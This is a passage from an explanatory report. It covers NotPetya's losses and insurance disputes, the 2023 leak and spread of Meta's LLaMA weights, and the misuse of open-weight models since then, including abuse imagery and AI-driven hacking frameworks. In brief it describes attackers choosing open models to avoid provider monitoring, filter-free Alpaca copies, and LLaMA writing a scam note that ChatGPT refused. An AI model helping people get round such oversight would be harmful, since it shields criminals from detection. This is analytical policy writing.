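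Up to 600 people at a time worked in the recovery centre. In ten days they rebuilt 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs, starting with the systems for the ports. *World's Biggest Shipper Back Online After Massive Cyberattack* (Smith, 2017) reported on 3 July that Maersk had all its systems running again, but the company's statement mentioned only its "key applications". Full recovery took about two months, or three according to Banks. According to Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*, Andy Powell, Maersk's security chief, said that more than 1,000 of the company's applications were never recovered.

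Even so, Maersk staff working by hand kept about 80% of the usual volume moving. Banks gave some of the credit to his company's openness about the attack. Port authorities knew what had happened, so they let Maersk move goods for four weeks and file the customs papers afterwards.

Maersk put its losses at $250 to $300 million, though some employees suspected this was too low. In 2025 Banks gave a figure of $700 million, excluding lost revenue. The company's figure is safer to use because it dates from the time of the attack, and Banks's numbers have changed. In 2019 he said Maersk had 6,200 servers, and in 2025 he said 16,500.

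### Testing the $10 billion estimate

A White House assessment put NotPetya's total damage at $10 billion, the figure usually cited. No public list of losses adds up to that amount. The six large corporate losses that *Wired* listed in 2018 total about $2.27 billion.

Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020), in *Pirates without Borders*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, searched company filings and newspapers for firms that NotPetya had hit directly. The losses they found for eight listed companies add up to about $1.8 billion:

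| Company | Loss in Crosignani and colleagues | Other figures |
|---|---|---|
| Merck | $670 million, for 2017 | $870 million; insurance claims of over $1.4 billion |
| FedEx (owner of TNT Express) | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Maersk | $300 million | $250–300 million; $700 million excluding lost revenue |
| Mondelez (snacks) | $180 million | Nearly $190 million |
| Reckitt Benckiser (consumer goods) | $117 million | – |
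| Nuance (speech software) | $92 million | – |
| Beiersdorf (skin care) | $43 million | – |
| WPP (advertising) | $15 million | – |

This is a minimum, since the study left out private companies, hospitals, government agencies and everything in Ukraine and Russia. It also left out the French building materials company Saint-Gobain because there was no usable data on its suppliers and customers.

Tom Johansmeyer, a reinsurance broker, traced about $4.9 billion in losses in a broader count for the Irregular Warfare Initiative. His total includes up to $560 million for Ukraine and uses the high figures for Merck and FedEx. Using the lower figures of $870 million for Merck and $400 million for FedEx would reduce it to about $3.5 billion. He assumed that other victims lost little, because large listed companies would have had to report a serious loss.

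That is reasonable for large listed companies, but much less reasonable for Ukrainian ones. Johansmeyer worked from a count of 80 victims in Russia and Ukraine combined, while Ukraine's cyber police confirmed more than 2,000 affected companies in Ukraine alone. His $245 million estimate for Russia is little more than a guess. He calculated what two large Russian companies would have lost at the same share of revenue as Maersk and Merck, then took 20% of that because the Russian companies had kept operating. He admitted that any percentage would seem arbitrary.

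Some of the missing billions may be losses to customers. When TNT could not deliver or Merck could not ship, the companies that depended on them lost money too. Crosignani and colleagues estimated these losses at $7.3 billion, four times those of the eight companies, and found them concentrated among customers with few alternative suppliers. Adding the direct losses brings the total to about $9.1 billion. But the estimate is fragile, because the first version of the study put customers' losses at $15 billion (Roland, 2020, *Biggest cyberattack ever caused $15 billion loss to customers*) and the revision a year later roughly halved that figure.

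The $10 billion figure is believable if it includes customers' losses, but at least half of it is unaccounted for if it covers only the organisations that NotPetya infected.

Besides causing financial losses, NotPetya left Merck unable to supply some vaccines to the US disease control agency and took radiation monitoring at Chernobyl offline. At the Heritage Valley hospitals in Pennsylvania, doctors lost access to patients' histories and laboratory records, and the computers used for surgery, cardiology and radiology were down for about a week. The court in the Merck case found no evidence that NotPetya had injured or killed anybody.

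### How much of it was in Ukraine

Most published estimates put 70 to 80% of the infected computers in Ukraine. Neowin's *Microsoft telemetry data reveals scale of Petya outbreak* reported that Microsoft estimated the share at over 70%, out of fewer than 20,000 infected machines worldwide. Johansmeyer cites 75% from ESET, and Minárik gives 80%.

These percentages can't cover all the infected machines. Merck alone had over 40,000, twice Microsoft's total for the world, and Maersk rebuilt 45,000 PCs. If most of those 85,000 computers were outside Ukraine, the country would have needed about 200,000 infected machines to account for 70% of the total, and 340,000 to account for 80%. That is possible, but nobody has counted that many. Microsoft and ESET could count only computers that reported to them, and large companies often use other security products. Ukraine was certainly hit hardest, but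 its share of the infected machines may have been well below 70%.

### What limited the damage

NotPetya spread through existing network connections and did not scan the wider Internet for victims, so a company with no office or partner in Ukraine was mostly safe, even if it had patched nothing. This is the main reason NotPetya reached fewer organisations than a worm like WannaCry could have.

NotPetya spread so fast inside a network that it soon ran short of machines to infect. If infections at Merck began with one machine and doubled at a steady rate, they doubled about every seven seconds to reach 10,000 in 90 seconds. The next doubling, to 20,000, took up to three and a half minutes, and after that the number only about doubled once more.

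Each copy also had a time limit. It spread for 60 minutes, unless its instructions gave another number, then restarted the computer and did not run again. (The command that started it through M.E.Doc ended in "30", presumably meaning half an hour.) Microsoft thought this limit reduced the worm's reach. It can't have helped much at Merck or Maersk, where most of the spreading was over in minutes. But it meant that a copy, unlike one of Stuxnet, could not stay active on a laptop for weeks until somebody connected it to another company's network.

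Separation between networks also limited the damage. WPP lost only about $15 million, which Crosignani and colleagues attribute to its systems not being fully integrated. Microsoft disconnected Ukraine from its network after learning that a supplier's device there was infected. Its security chief said they had only seconds to decide, according to ITPro's *Microsoft cut off entirety of Ukraine from its network during NotPetya attacks*. Maersk took hours to do the same.

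NotPetya attacked only Windows. It did not affect Maersk's Linux machines, mainframes or main data storage, so the company's backups survived, although the index to them was on an infected server. Banks concluded that a company should assume it will lose any backup connected to its network.

### Did the attackers mean to hit other countries?

In February 2018 the American and British governments blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. Ukraine also blamed Russia, which denied responsibility. In October 2020 a grand jury in Pittsburgh indicted six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency, for a series of attacks that included NotPetya. The grand jury accused four of them of writing parts of the program.

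The US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* put the losses of just three victims at nearly $1 billion: Heritage Valley, TNT Express and an unnamed American drug maker, presumably Merck. The figure is about right, since FedEx and Merck together reported $1.07 billion. Ward's *6 Russian intelligence officers indicted by U.S. for alleged cyber attacks* (2020) gave the number of NotPetya's victims as more than 300. That must be far too low if it is meant as a complete count, given the 2,000 companies hit in Ukraine. No court had tested the charges when the department announced them.

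The GRU may not have intended to hurt companies abroad. ESET thought at the time that the attackers had underestimated how far the program would spread, and ESET (2018) called the harm to large corporations around the world "most probably" unintended. The decision to use EternalBlue only on local networks supports this, since WannaCry had just demonstrated how to attack the whole Internet with it. Minárik suggests that the limit was meant to make the attack more targeted. NotPetya also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft and the steelmaker Evraz, and it's hard to see why Russian intelligence would have wanted that.

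Talos disagreed, judging that the targets were Ukraine and any organisation that had chosen to do business there. Steinberg and colleagues go further and describe the attack as a warning to foreign companies that worked in Ukraine. The backdoor gives this view some support. It had been sending the attackers each company's registration number for weeks, so they could have identified the companies that belonged to multinationals and spared them, but there is no sign that they did. Talos also pointed out that by exposing the backdoor, the attackers gave up secret access to 80% of Ukrainian businesses, which suggests that they had thought the operation through.

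The evidence fits recklessness better than a plan to damage world trade. The attackers must have known that foreign companies used M.E.Doc, because Ukrainian tax rules left those companies little choice. They may not have realised that a copy in Odessa could reach every Maersk office within minutes. But they took none of the care that Stuxnet's makers had taken to keep its payload from doing damage beyond its target. NotPetya checked which antivirus program was running, but neither ESET nor Microsoft reports that it checked which country it was in.

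### Who pays for the damage

Merck had 26 "all risks" property insurance policies, which together covered up to $1.75 billion above a deductible of $150 million. The policies expressly covered the destruction of computer data but excluded loss from "hostile or warlike action" by a government, its military or its agents. Most of the insurers cited this exclusion and refused to pay.

A trial judge rejected the insurers' case in December 2021. On appeal, the insurers argued that "hostile" covered any government action that showed ill will or a desire to do harm. The Appellate Division ruled against them in May 2023, holding that the exclusion required military action and that courts must read exclusions narrowly. The exclusion did not apply to an attack on a commercial supplier of accounting software and its civilian customers, even if a government was behind it, so the judges did not need to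 decide whether Russia was responsible.

They compared the case with earlier disputes. In one, a military flare drifted onto a milk plant in Vietnam and burned it, and a court applied a war exclusion because the flare was part of a military operation. In another, hijackers blew up an empty airliner, and a court made the insurers pay.

By the time of the appeal, many of Merck's insurers had settled, and about $699 million was still in dispute with the other eight. The New Jersey Supreme Court agreed to hear the case. In January 2024, just before a hearing that could have set a national precedent, Merck settled with the remaining insurers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends 'Warlike' Act Claim* (2024). Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported that the terms are confidential,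 so outsiders don't know how much of the loss the insurers bore.

Mondelez and Zurich Insurance settled a similar dispute out of court in October 2022. That left the two Merck decisions as the only rulings on the question, according to the insurance data company Zywave.

Those rulings favour only policyholders whose policies have similar wording. The appeal judges declined to say which cyberattacks would count as warlike. The trial judge had pointed out that insurers knew about attacks by governments and could have rewritten the exclusion, and they have since done so. K&L Gates' *After Important Cyber Insurance Victory for Policyholders* (2023), a law firm's commentary, discusses the insurers' proposed changes immediately after the ruling. If courts uphold the new exclusions, the next company in Merck's position may have to bear the loss itself.

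The ruling did not help businesses that lost money because a supplier's systems were down. Maersk compensated some customers and reportedly gave one a seven-figure cheque. But the head of an American trucking association estimated that truckers and their companies had tens of millions of dollars in unreimbursed costs.

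## The leak of Meta's LLaMA weights in 2023

Meta announced LLaMA, a family of AI models, on 24 February 2023. Unlike NotPetya, LLaMA spread because people wanted it. People copied the files faster than Meta could get anybody to delete them.

LLaMA is a language model, which predicts how a piece of text continues. It came in four sizes, with about 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion weights. On the day of the announcement, Willison (2023), a programmer who writes about AI, quoted the claim in Meta's paper that the 13-billion-weight version beat OpenAI's GPT-3 on most benchmarks at a tenth of the size. That version could also run on a single graphics processor, the kind of chip that does most AI calculation, whereas GPT-3 ran only on OpenAI's servers. These results were striking in early 2023, though later models soon did much better.

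Meta published the code for running LLaMA but not the weights. Researchers at universities, public bodies, civil society groups and industry laboratories could apply for the weights, and Meta decided case by case. Approved applicants agreed to a non-commercial licence and received a download link. Once they had downloaded the weights, Meta had no technical control over what they did with them.

### One week to a public torrent

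On 3 March a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, an anonymous message board, in a thread where people tried out chatbots. (Analytics India Magazine's *Meta's LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* dates the post to the evening before.) Somebody then proposed adding the torrent link beside the application form on Meta's LLaMA page on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. The proposal was titled "save bandwidth by using a torrent to distribute more efficiently".

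Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called the leak the first time a major technology company's proprietary AI model had leaked to the public. Meta did not deny the leak. A spokesperson said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process", and that the company still thought its approach balanced responsibility and openness. Matthew Di Ferrante, an engineer who had both the leaked and official files, compared them for The Verge's *Meta's powerful AI language model has leaked online* and found that they matched.

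A torrent lets people share a file without storing it on a central server. The first sharer's software divides the file into pieces and computes a fingerprint for each one, a short string that would change if anything in the piece changed. Other people get the fingerprints through a small file or a line of text called a magnet link. Their software finds users who already have some of the pieces, downloads those pieces, checks each against its fingerprint and puts the file together.

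The same software also uploads, which turns a downloader into a distributor. Cognella (2026), a publisher that accuses Meta of obtaining copyrighted books by torrent, describes how this works in its complaint. Suppose a file has 1,000 pieces, and the original uploader goes offline after sending each piece to at least one downloader. No downloader has the whole file yet, but they can trade pieces until they all do.

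Deleting the 4chan post would have removed one link to LLaMA but none of the files. Some torrents rely on a tracker, a server that helps users find one another, but the software can usually find other users without one. A torrent stops working if everyone with a complete set of pieces stops sharing, which happens to files that few people want.

### Presser's copy

Shawn Presser, an independent researcher who posts on GitHub as shawwn, started downloading the torrent and saw that it would take more than 16 hours. In the files that had already arrived, he found the leaker's personal download link, left there by mistake. The link still worked, and he used it to download the weights directly from Meta's servers at 220 megabytes a second. At that speed, the full set of about 235 gigabytes takes 18 minutes.

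Presser announced the link publicly, and Meta shut it off within two hours. It took him 90 minutes to put a copy of all the files on Cloudflare, a hosting company whose new storage service did not charge for downloads. Most hosts would have billed him for the traffic, since a thousand full downloads come to 235 terabytes. He then changed his download script to fetch the weights from Cloudflare. He assumed that thousands of people used the script, but he had no count.

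In the notes published with the script, shawwn describes checking the files by pointing torrent software at the copy he had downloaded from Meta. The software began uploading to others at once, which meant that every piece matched its fingerprint. By the end of that weekend, the same weights were available from at least two independent sources, and shutting down either one would not have affected the other.

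Presser thought Meta could identify the leaker by checking its list of personal links for the one in the torrent. Identifying the leaker might have deterred future leaks, but it would not have brought back any copies.

### What Meta managed to remove

Meta could shut off the download link on its own, but the other steps required other companies to act.

On 6 March, Meta asked Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, to remove copies of the weights that users had uploaded. Hugging Face complied, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload more copies. The removal did not affect copies that people had already downloaded from the site.

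Two weeks later Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice, dated 20 March, against Presser's repository, the folder where he had published the script. The notice named only that repository but stated that all or most of its forks, the copies made by other users, infringed to the same extent. When a complainant states this about a large network of forks, GitHub applies the notice to the whole network, and on 21 March it did so for all 403 repositories.

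Presser's repository held a script and a page of notes, but not the weights. Those were on Cloudflare, in the torrent and on people's own disks, none of which the takedown notice mentioned. Anyone who had saved the script could keep using it for as long as Cloudflare hosted the files.

It is also unclear whether a download script infringes anything. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Takedown Notice* says that web addresses and data are generally not copyrightable, and the script mainly told a computer where to find data. In its notice, Meta relied on its rights in LLaMA itself and accused the site of "facilitating" downloads.

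Under the DMCA, the American law behind such notices, a site usually removes the material without judging the claim, and the user can object with a counter-notice. GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice* says the material goes back up after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner has sued. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count*, summarising a Business Insider report, says the user filed a counter-notice arguing that copyright did not cover the material. GitHub restored it, and Meta apparently took no further legal action.

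Henderson and Lemley write in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) that Meta eventually gave up on takedowns as copies of the weights multiplied and people began to contest the takedowns. Continuing would have meant litigating a question that Meta had good reason to avoid.

### Whether anybody owns a set of weights

Meta claimed to own the copyright or some other exclusive right in LLaMA. Henderson, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, doubt that American law gives a developer copyright in model weights.

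US copyright protects the work of human authors. Meta's engineers chose the training data and the method, but a program set the weights, and nobody decided that a particular weight should be 0.1 rather than 0.2. The US Copyright Office has refused to register images that AI systems made from people's prompts, comparing a prompt to the instructions a client gives an artist. Henderson and Lemley think training a model involves about as little direct authorship as prompting one. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and they think this exclusion probably covers weights because they are purely functional.

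The best argument on Meta's side is that weights resemble ordinary software. Courts protect object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs, even though no one wrote them one by one and hardly anyone can read them. People who downloaded LLaMA copied it whole, as software pirates do. Henderson and Lemley answer that weights, unlike object code, are not a translation of something a programmer wrote by hand.

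A developer could instead claim copyright in the weights as a compilation of its training data. But Meta did not own most of that data, and collecting whatever is available on the Internet hardly counts as a creative selection. It would also be awkward for Meta to argue this while AI companies are denying authors' claims, made in lawsuits, that the models contain copies of their books.

Other writers leave the matter more open. *Training Foundation Models as Data Compression* (2024) says it is undecided whether choosing the data, algorithms and settings is enough to make a developer the author of the weights. It also suggests that weights may be a compressed copy of the training data, in which case the rights could belong to the people who wrote the data. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that there was still no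 settled precedent more than three years after the leak, though it also describes copyright in weights as unlikely.

Meta also had its licence, but a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Meta could have sued the approved researcher who leaked the weights for breach of contract, but not a stranger who got them from a torrent.

Even a clear copyright in the weights would not have let Meta recall every copy. It would have helped Meta against hosting companies and businesses that wanted to sell products built on LLaMA, because they can be identified and served with legal demands. It would have done little about a student with the files on an external drive, and among a thousand such people, a few would almost certainly have kept their copies.

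### llama.cpp and smaller files

At first, many people who tried the leaked model were disappointed. Presser found that this was partly because of the code Meta supplied for generating text. Its default settings made the model choose words too randomly and did nothing to limit repetition. He changed the settings and published the result on 7 March, four days after the torrent appeared. People could now get much better text from the same weights.

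Hardware was a bigger obstacle. The files stored each weight in 16 bits, or two bytes, so the largest model alone took up about 130 gigabytes, far more than the memory of an ordinary computer. The answer was quantization, which stores each weight less precisely. Four bits can represent only 16 different values. If a group of weights all lie between –0.8 and 0.7, a program can round each of them to the nearest tenth, and a weight of 0.2371 becomes 0.2. The model loses some accuracy, but its file shrinks to about a quarter of the size:

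| Model | Weights (billions) | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 6.7 | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| 13B | 13.0 | 26.0 GB | 13.0 GB | 6.5 GB |
| 33B | 32.5 | 65.0 GB | 32.5 GB | 16.3 GB |
| 65B | 65.2 | 130.4 GB | 65.2 GB | 32.6 GB |

(The sizes are the number of weights times the bytes for each. Real quantized files are slightly larger, because they also store the scale for each group.)

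On 10 March, a week after the torrent, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran LLaMA on a computer's ordinary processor, without special graphics hardware. With 4-bit weights, the smallest model fitted easily on a laptop. *Runaway LLaMA* reports that Willison had the 13-billion-parameter version working on a MacBook, and within days others had the smallest one running on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a tiny, cheap computer.

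llama.cpp contained no weights, so Meta had little to object to. By early April outside developers were improving it. Justine (2023), announcing a faster way of loading the files, told new users to request access from Meta. Some presumably did. But the program ran just as well on weights from the torrent, and every improvement to it made those more useful.

### Alpaca and Vicuna

LLaMA could continue a text, but it had no training in answering questions or following instructions. On 13 March researchers at Stanford announced Alpaca, a version of the smallest LLaMA model that could follow instructions. For less than $600 in total, they had one of OpenAI's models write 52,000 examples of instructions with suitable answers, then fine-tuned LLaMA on them.

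Stanford put a demonstration of Alpaca online but held back the weights while it talked to Meta. About a week later it took the demonstration down, citing hosting costs and weak content filters. This ended access immediately for everybody because the demonstration ran on a server that Stanford controlled. But the training code and the 52,000 examples stayed public, so anyone with the leaked LLaMA weights and a few hours on rented hardware could make a close equivalent of Alpaca without a content filter.

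Vicuna followed at the end of March, from researchers at Berkeley and other universities. They fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. To respect Meta's licence, they first published only the differences between Vicuna's weights and LLaMA's. If a weight was 0.31 in LLaMA and 0.34 in Vicuna, the file contained 0.03. The differences were useless without the original weights, which the researchers expected users to get from Meta, but anyone who had downloaded the leaked weights by torrent could add the differences to those just as easily.

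Complete copies of Vicuna soon circulated too. In a Hugging Face discussion titled *Could someone put this file in a torrent, please?*, the user edmundronald asked for a backup of one of the files. Another user asked why, since the site was fast enough, and was told that a torrent would protect against a takedown by Meta. People had evidently learned from Meta's earlier takedown requests to make spare copies.

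By then, a recall of LLaMA would also have had to cover the models derived from it. A complete copy of Vicuna, one such model, could do nearly everything LLaMA could and was better at conversation, so deleting every copy of LLaMA would have left nearly all of its abilities in circulation.

### The senators' letter and Llama 2

On 6 June 2023 two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about the leak. Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired the Senate subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law, and Hawley was its senior Republican. They argued that Meta should have expected the weights to spread because it had distributed them widely with few protections. They asked how it had assessed the risks beforehand and what it had done since to limit the damage.

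They gave the example of a request to write a note pretending to be somebody's son who needs money to get out of trouble. They wrote that ChatGPT refused, while LLaMA produced the note. The difference is real but probably small in practice, because a swindler could leave out the word "pretending" and ask ChatGPT for a letter from a son to his parents.

The senators' letter had no legal force, and by June Meta could not have retrieved the weights anyway, but the senators could still hope to influence Meta's next release. Six weeks later, on 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 in partnership with Microsoft. This time anyone who accepted the licence could download the weights, and most businesses could use them commercially.

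The decision was less of a reversal than it looks, because Meta had said days after the leak that it would not end its open research practices (Guzman, 2023, *Meta's large language model leak awakens debate over open or closed A.I*). Stella Biderman, who directed the AI research group EleutherAI, told The Verge that the leak would damage trust between companies and academics and make it harder to release models, but that did not happen at Meta.

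Llama 2 came with more protection than its predecessor. Meta used human ratings to train the conversational versions to give safer answers. It also published the base versions without that training, so a user who disliked the safeguards did not need to remove them. An acceptable use policy banned a list of harmful uses. Meta pointed to that policy in 2024, when a US agency asked about the risks of open models, but Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce such terms.

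After July 2023 there was little reason to recall the first LLaMA. A better model from the same company was a free download.

### The forecasts of March 2023 and what followed

After the leak, security researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people to expect "loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts". Phishing messages trick people into giving away passwords or money. CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online* called it "eminently possible" to produce spam and disinformation with LLaMA, but said that getting it to help with explosives or malicious software would take further training and some skill. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research institute in Washington, told CyberScoop that Meta had ended up in the worst possible position, with a model still fairly closed to the public but open to any criminal who looked for it.

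Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, worried more about unknown dangers than known ones. Nobody fully knew what these models could do, so each widely distributed model raised the chance that someone would discover a dangerous ability after the model could no longer be withdrawn. A lack of phishing does not refute this, because the risk Clark described grows as more models come out, and many could be released without harm before one causes it.

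Presser expected little harm. He recalled similar warnings about GPT-2, a much weaker OpenAI model from 2019, which "certainly didn't cause wide-scale societal harm". He also expected somebody to train LLaMA using human ratings, as OpenAI had done to turn GPT-3 into ChatGPT, probably within a year or so and two at most. Meta did this with Llama 2 a little over four months later.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton researchers, wrote that people had been predicting a wave of malicious use for some time, but that there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count students cheating or websites full of AI-written junk, because the people responsible did not intend harm. That distinction is defensible, but it excludes some of what others meant by spam. They were also writing within days of the leak, too early to assess its effects.

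Nobody has publicly traced a wave of phishing or spam to the leaked weights, although some forecasters expected one. In the best-documented abuse from that month, users prompted a chatbot nicknamed BasedGPT, which ran on the 13-billion-parameter model, into producing hate speech. Its maker, software engineer Alfredo Ortega, said he had downloaded the weights legitimately, so that case may be unrelated to the leak.

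There are three plausible reasons for this, and they lead to different expectations about later releases.

LLaMA may not have been capable enough to do much damage. It was roughly on a par with the 2020 model GPT-3, and running it unmodified required expertise and expensive hardware. Biderman called the computing demands the "number one constraint" on its use. These barriers can explain why little happened in March, but llama.cpp, Alpaca and Vicuna had lowered both within four weeks. Limited ability is also a poor explanation for the lack of phishing, since a model that can write a convincing letter from a son in trouble can write a phishing email. It better explains why more serious fears, such as help with weapons, did not come true. If limited ability protected people, open models become more dangerous as they improve.

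People with bad intentions may also have had other tools that served them just as well. The risk that matters is therefore the marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do by other means. A spammer who switches from ChatGPT to LLaMA does not add to the total amount of spam. ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, and anyone could already download open models such as GPT-NeoX-20B and BLOOM, though LLaMA was better. Safeguards on hosted models did not necessarily stop phishing either. Henderson and Lemley ask how a provider could block a phishing email that looks identical to a harmless one. They also point out that in 2024 OpenAI found covert influence operations using its hosted models, so the people running them evidently did not need leaked weights.

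The last possibility is that the leaked weights did more harm than anybody knows. An email doesn't show which model generated it, and Meta gets no records from people who run LLaMA at home. OpenAI could find the influence operations because they ran on its servers. If investigators could link one misuse in a hundred to the model used, and each case were independent, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that a hundred misuses produced no known case.

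For phishing and spam, the substitutes for LLaMA seem to be the main reason no surge was seen after the leak. They were cheap and good enough, and some people are known to have misused them. Poor measurement cannot be the whole explanation, because victims would have noticed a large increase in fraud no matter what wrote the messages. But it could easily hide a modest increase, which is about the most that a model of LLaMA's ability would have caused when ChatGPT was already available.

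## Openly available model weights since LLaMA

Easy access to ChatGPT probably limited the harm from the leaked LLaMA weights, but hosted models only limit the harm from open weights when they suit the user's purpose equally well. They are less suitable for people who make sexual images of children, because a company that runs an image model on its own servers can refuse a request, record it and report the user.

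### Abuse images made with open models

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a British charity whose analysts assess child sexual abuse material and work to get it taken offline. In the first half of 2026, they assessed 6,310 AI-generated images that met the legal definition (bdnews24.com, *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026*, 2026). That was 40% more than the total of 4,512 for all of 2025 (Pandey, *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, 2026), so the monthly rate was 2.8 times as high.

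The comparison makes 2025 look slightly better than it was, because that year seems to have been a low one for still images. IWF's *‘Dangerous’ AI child sexual abuse reaches record high* (2026) gives 8,029 images and videos for 2025, up 14% on the year before, so the 2024 total must have been about 7,040. Only 13 of those were videos. In 2025 the analysts found 3,443 videos, according to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). The number of still images therefore fell by about a third in 2025. The new half-year figures cover only still images, as InternetUA's *Кількість створених ШІ зображень із насильством над дітьми у 2026 році* (2026) points out, so they leave out videos, which had been growing fastest.

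All these counts depend on what people report and where analysts look, and one large collection can change a year's total. AI material is still a small share of what the charity handles. But Report Remove, a British service that helps children get sexual images of themselves taken down, has also recorded an increase. By October 2026 it had received 420 reports that year of images the children thought were faked or altered, compared with 397 in all of 2025.

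There is no count of how many of the images came from open models. Some files contain a record of the software that made them, but it is easy to remove. The IWF calls open models offenders' "tool of choice", based on its analysts' observation of offenders' forums. Forum members warn one another against hosted image generators because the operator might trace them, and some forums ban anyone who tries to use one. In December 2025 the analysts found a single forum offering 202 specialised models, some trained to reproduce the likeness of identified victims.

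This is good evidence about people who frequent such forums but weaker evidence about others. A teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate, for example, is more likely to use an app or website than to download model weights.

Many of the specialised models are small add-on files that change what a general image model produces. They work offline and are easy to pass on privately, so people who already have one can keep using and sharing it after a website removes it.

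Runway, an American AI company, published Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open image model, in October 2022. In December 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported on LAION-5B, the list of more than five billion image links from which the model's makers had drawn its training data. He found over 3,200 links to suspected child abuse images, and outside organisations confirmed about 1,000 of them. He urged websites to stop distributing models based on Stable Diffusion 1.5 unless someone had added safeguards.

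Runway took down the main Hugging Face page for Stable Diffusion 1.5 at the end of August 2024, nearly two years after releasing the model. By then many people had already downloaded it. Another Hugging Face page, labelled as a mirror of the deleted one, still offered the same weights, so anyone whose program fetched them from the old address only had to switch to the new one. In the same week, the organisation behind LAION-5B published a cleaned list with 2,236 links removed. The cleaned list may help with future models, but it didn't change those already trained on the old list.

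### What is known about attackers

The evidence on hacking is newer and harder to interpret. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) that it had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. The attackers use what the agency calls agentic offensive frameworks, which are programs that let an AI model run an attack step by step. Their developers intended them for red teaming, in which an organisation hires people to attack its own systems and find the weak points.

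A framework needs a model to drive it. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) quotes the agency as blaming the frameworks' wide availability "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". The resellers sell access to hosted models without the provider's permission. The agency did not say how many attackers used each, so we cannot tell how many attacks would have failed without open weights. The provider of a hosted model can close an account, but the attacker who was using it can presumably switch to an open model the same day.

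Providers' records can't show the full extent of misuse either. Mishcon de Reya, a law firm, noted in a summary of Anthropic's data on misuse that Anthropic sees only what people do with its own models, and that skilled attackers may choose open ones to avoid being watched. If so, a smaller share of misuse will be visible to anyone as open models improve.

The agency also found that none of the weaknesses the attackers exploited were new, and that the tools gave them nothing a typical attacker could not already get. The programs work faster than people, search exhaustively and cost little to run, but their activity on a network is conspicuous, so defenders can detect them easily for now. The agency thought ordinary good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen.

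Two of the limits from 2023 look different for hacking and for abuse images. Hackers still have substitutes for open models, and their victims can still defend themselves, as computer owners did against EternalBlue by installing Microsoft's patch in 2017. A child whose face is in someone's model has no comparable defense.

### How far behind open models are

The third limit was ability, and open models are now much closer to the best closed ones than LLaMA was.

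*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days open models trail closed ones. For each open model, it finds the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that combines many tests. The best open model on 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro from China, scored 337, which a closed model, Claude Fable 5.1, had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

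The gap was 64 days on 4 November, when Kimi's weights came out. It then grew by a day every day because no better open model had appeared. Figures measured on release day therefore make the gap look smaller than it usually is.

Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an average of four months since January 2026 on its own general index. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report in favour of open models, puts the lag at 4.4 months for the length of task that a model can complete. For hacking ability, the UK's AI Security Institute found four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In October, Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, found the gap his title gives. An analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open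 models?*, found a difference between tests whose questions are public and tests whose questions are secret:

| What the test measures | Lag of the best open models | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, 3 December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| General ability, average since January 2026 | 4 months | Epoch AI |
| Length of task | 4.4 months | Mozilla |
| Hacking, August 2026 | 4–7 months | Semafor |
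| Hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Various abilities, public questions | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Various abilities, secret questions | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |

The last two rows suggest that open models do worse on questions their developers could not have trained on. If so, the true lag is longer than most of the table implies.

Whether the gap is shrinking depends on who measures it. Semafor's headline says that open models are catching up. Mozilla's figures imply the same: the length of task that open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, against 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would draw level in about eleven months. But Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported in June that the gap had widened slightly since October 2025, when Epoch AI had put it at three months. Raschka's figures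 for release day show no steady trend at all, with 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, and 95 for Kimi K3. (The analysis of 17 benchmarks has the gap at its smallest around the release of DeepSeek-R1, which for Raschka was one of the more distant.)

The uncertainty in any single model's score is large, so averages over many models are more reliable. Epoch AI gives Kimi K2.6, an open model from April 2026, a score of 151.6, with a plausible range of 148 to 159. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released three days later, scored 158, which is within that range.

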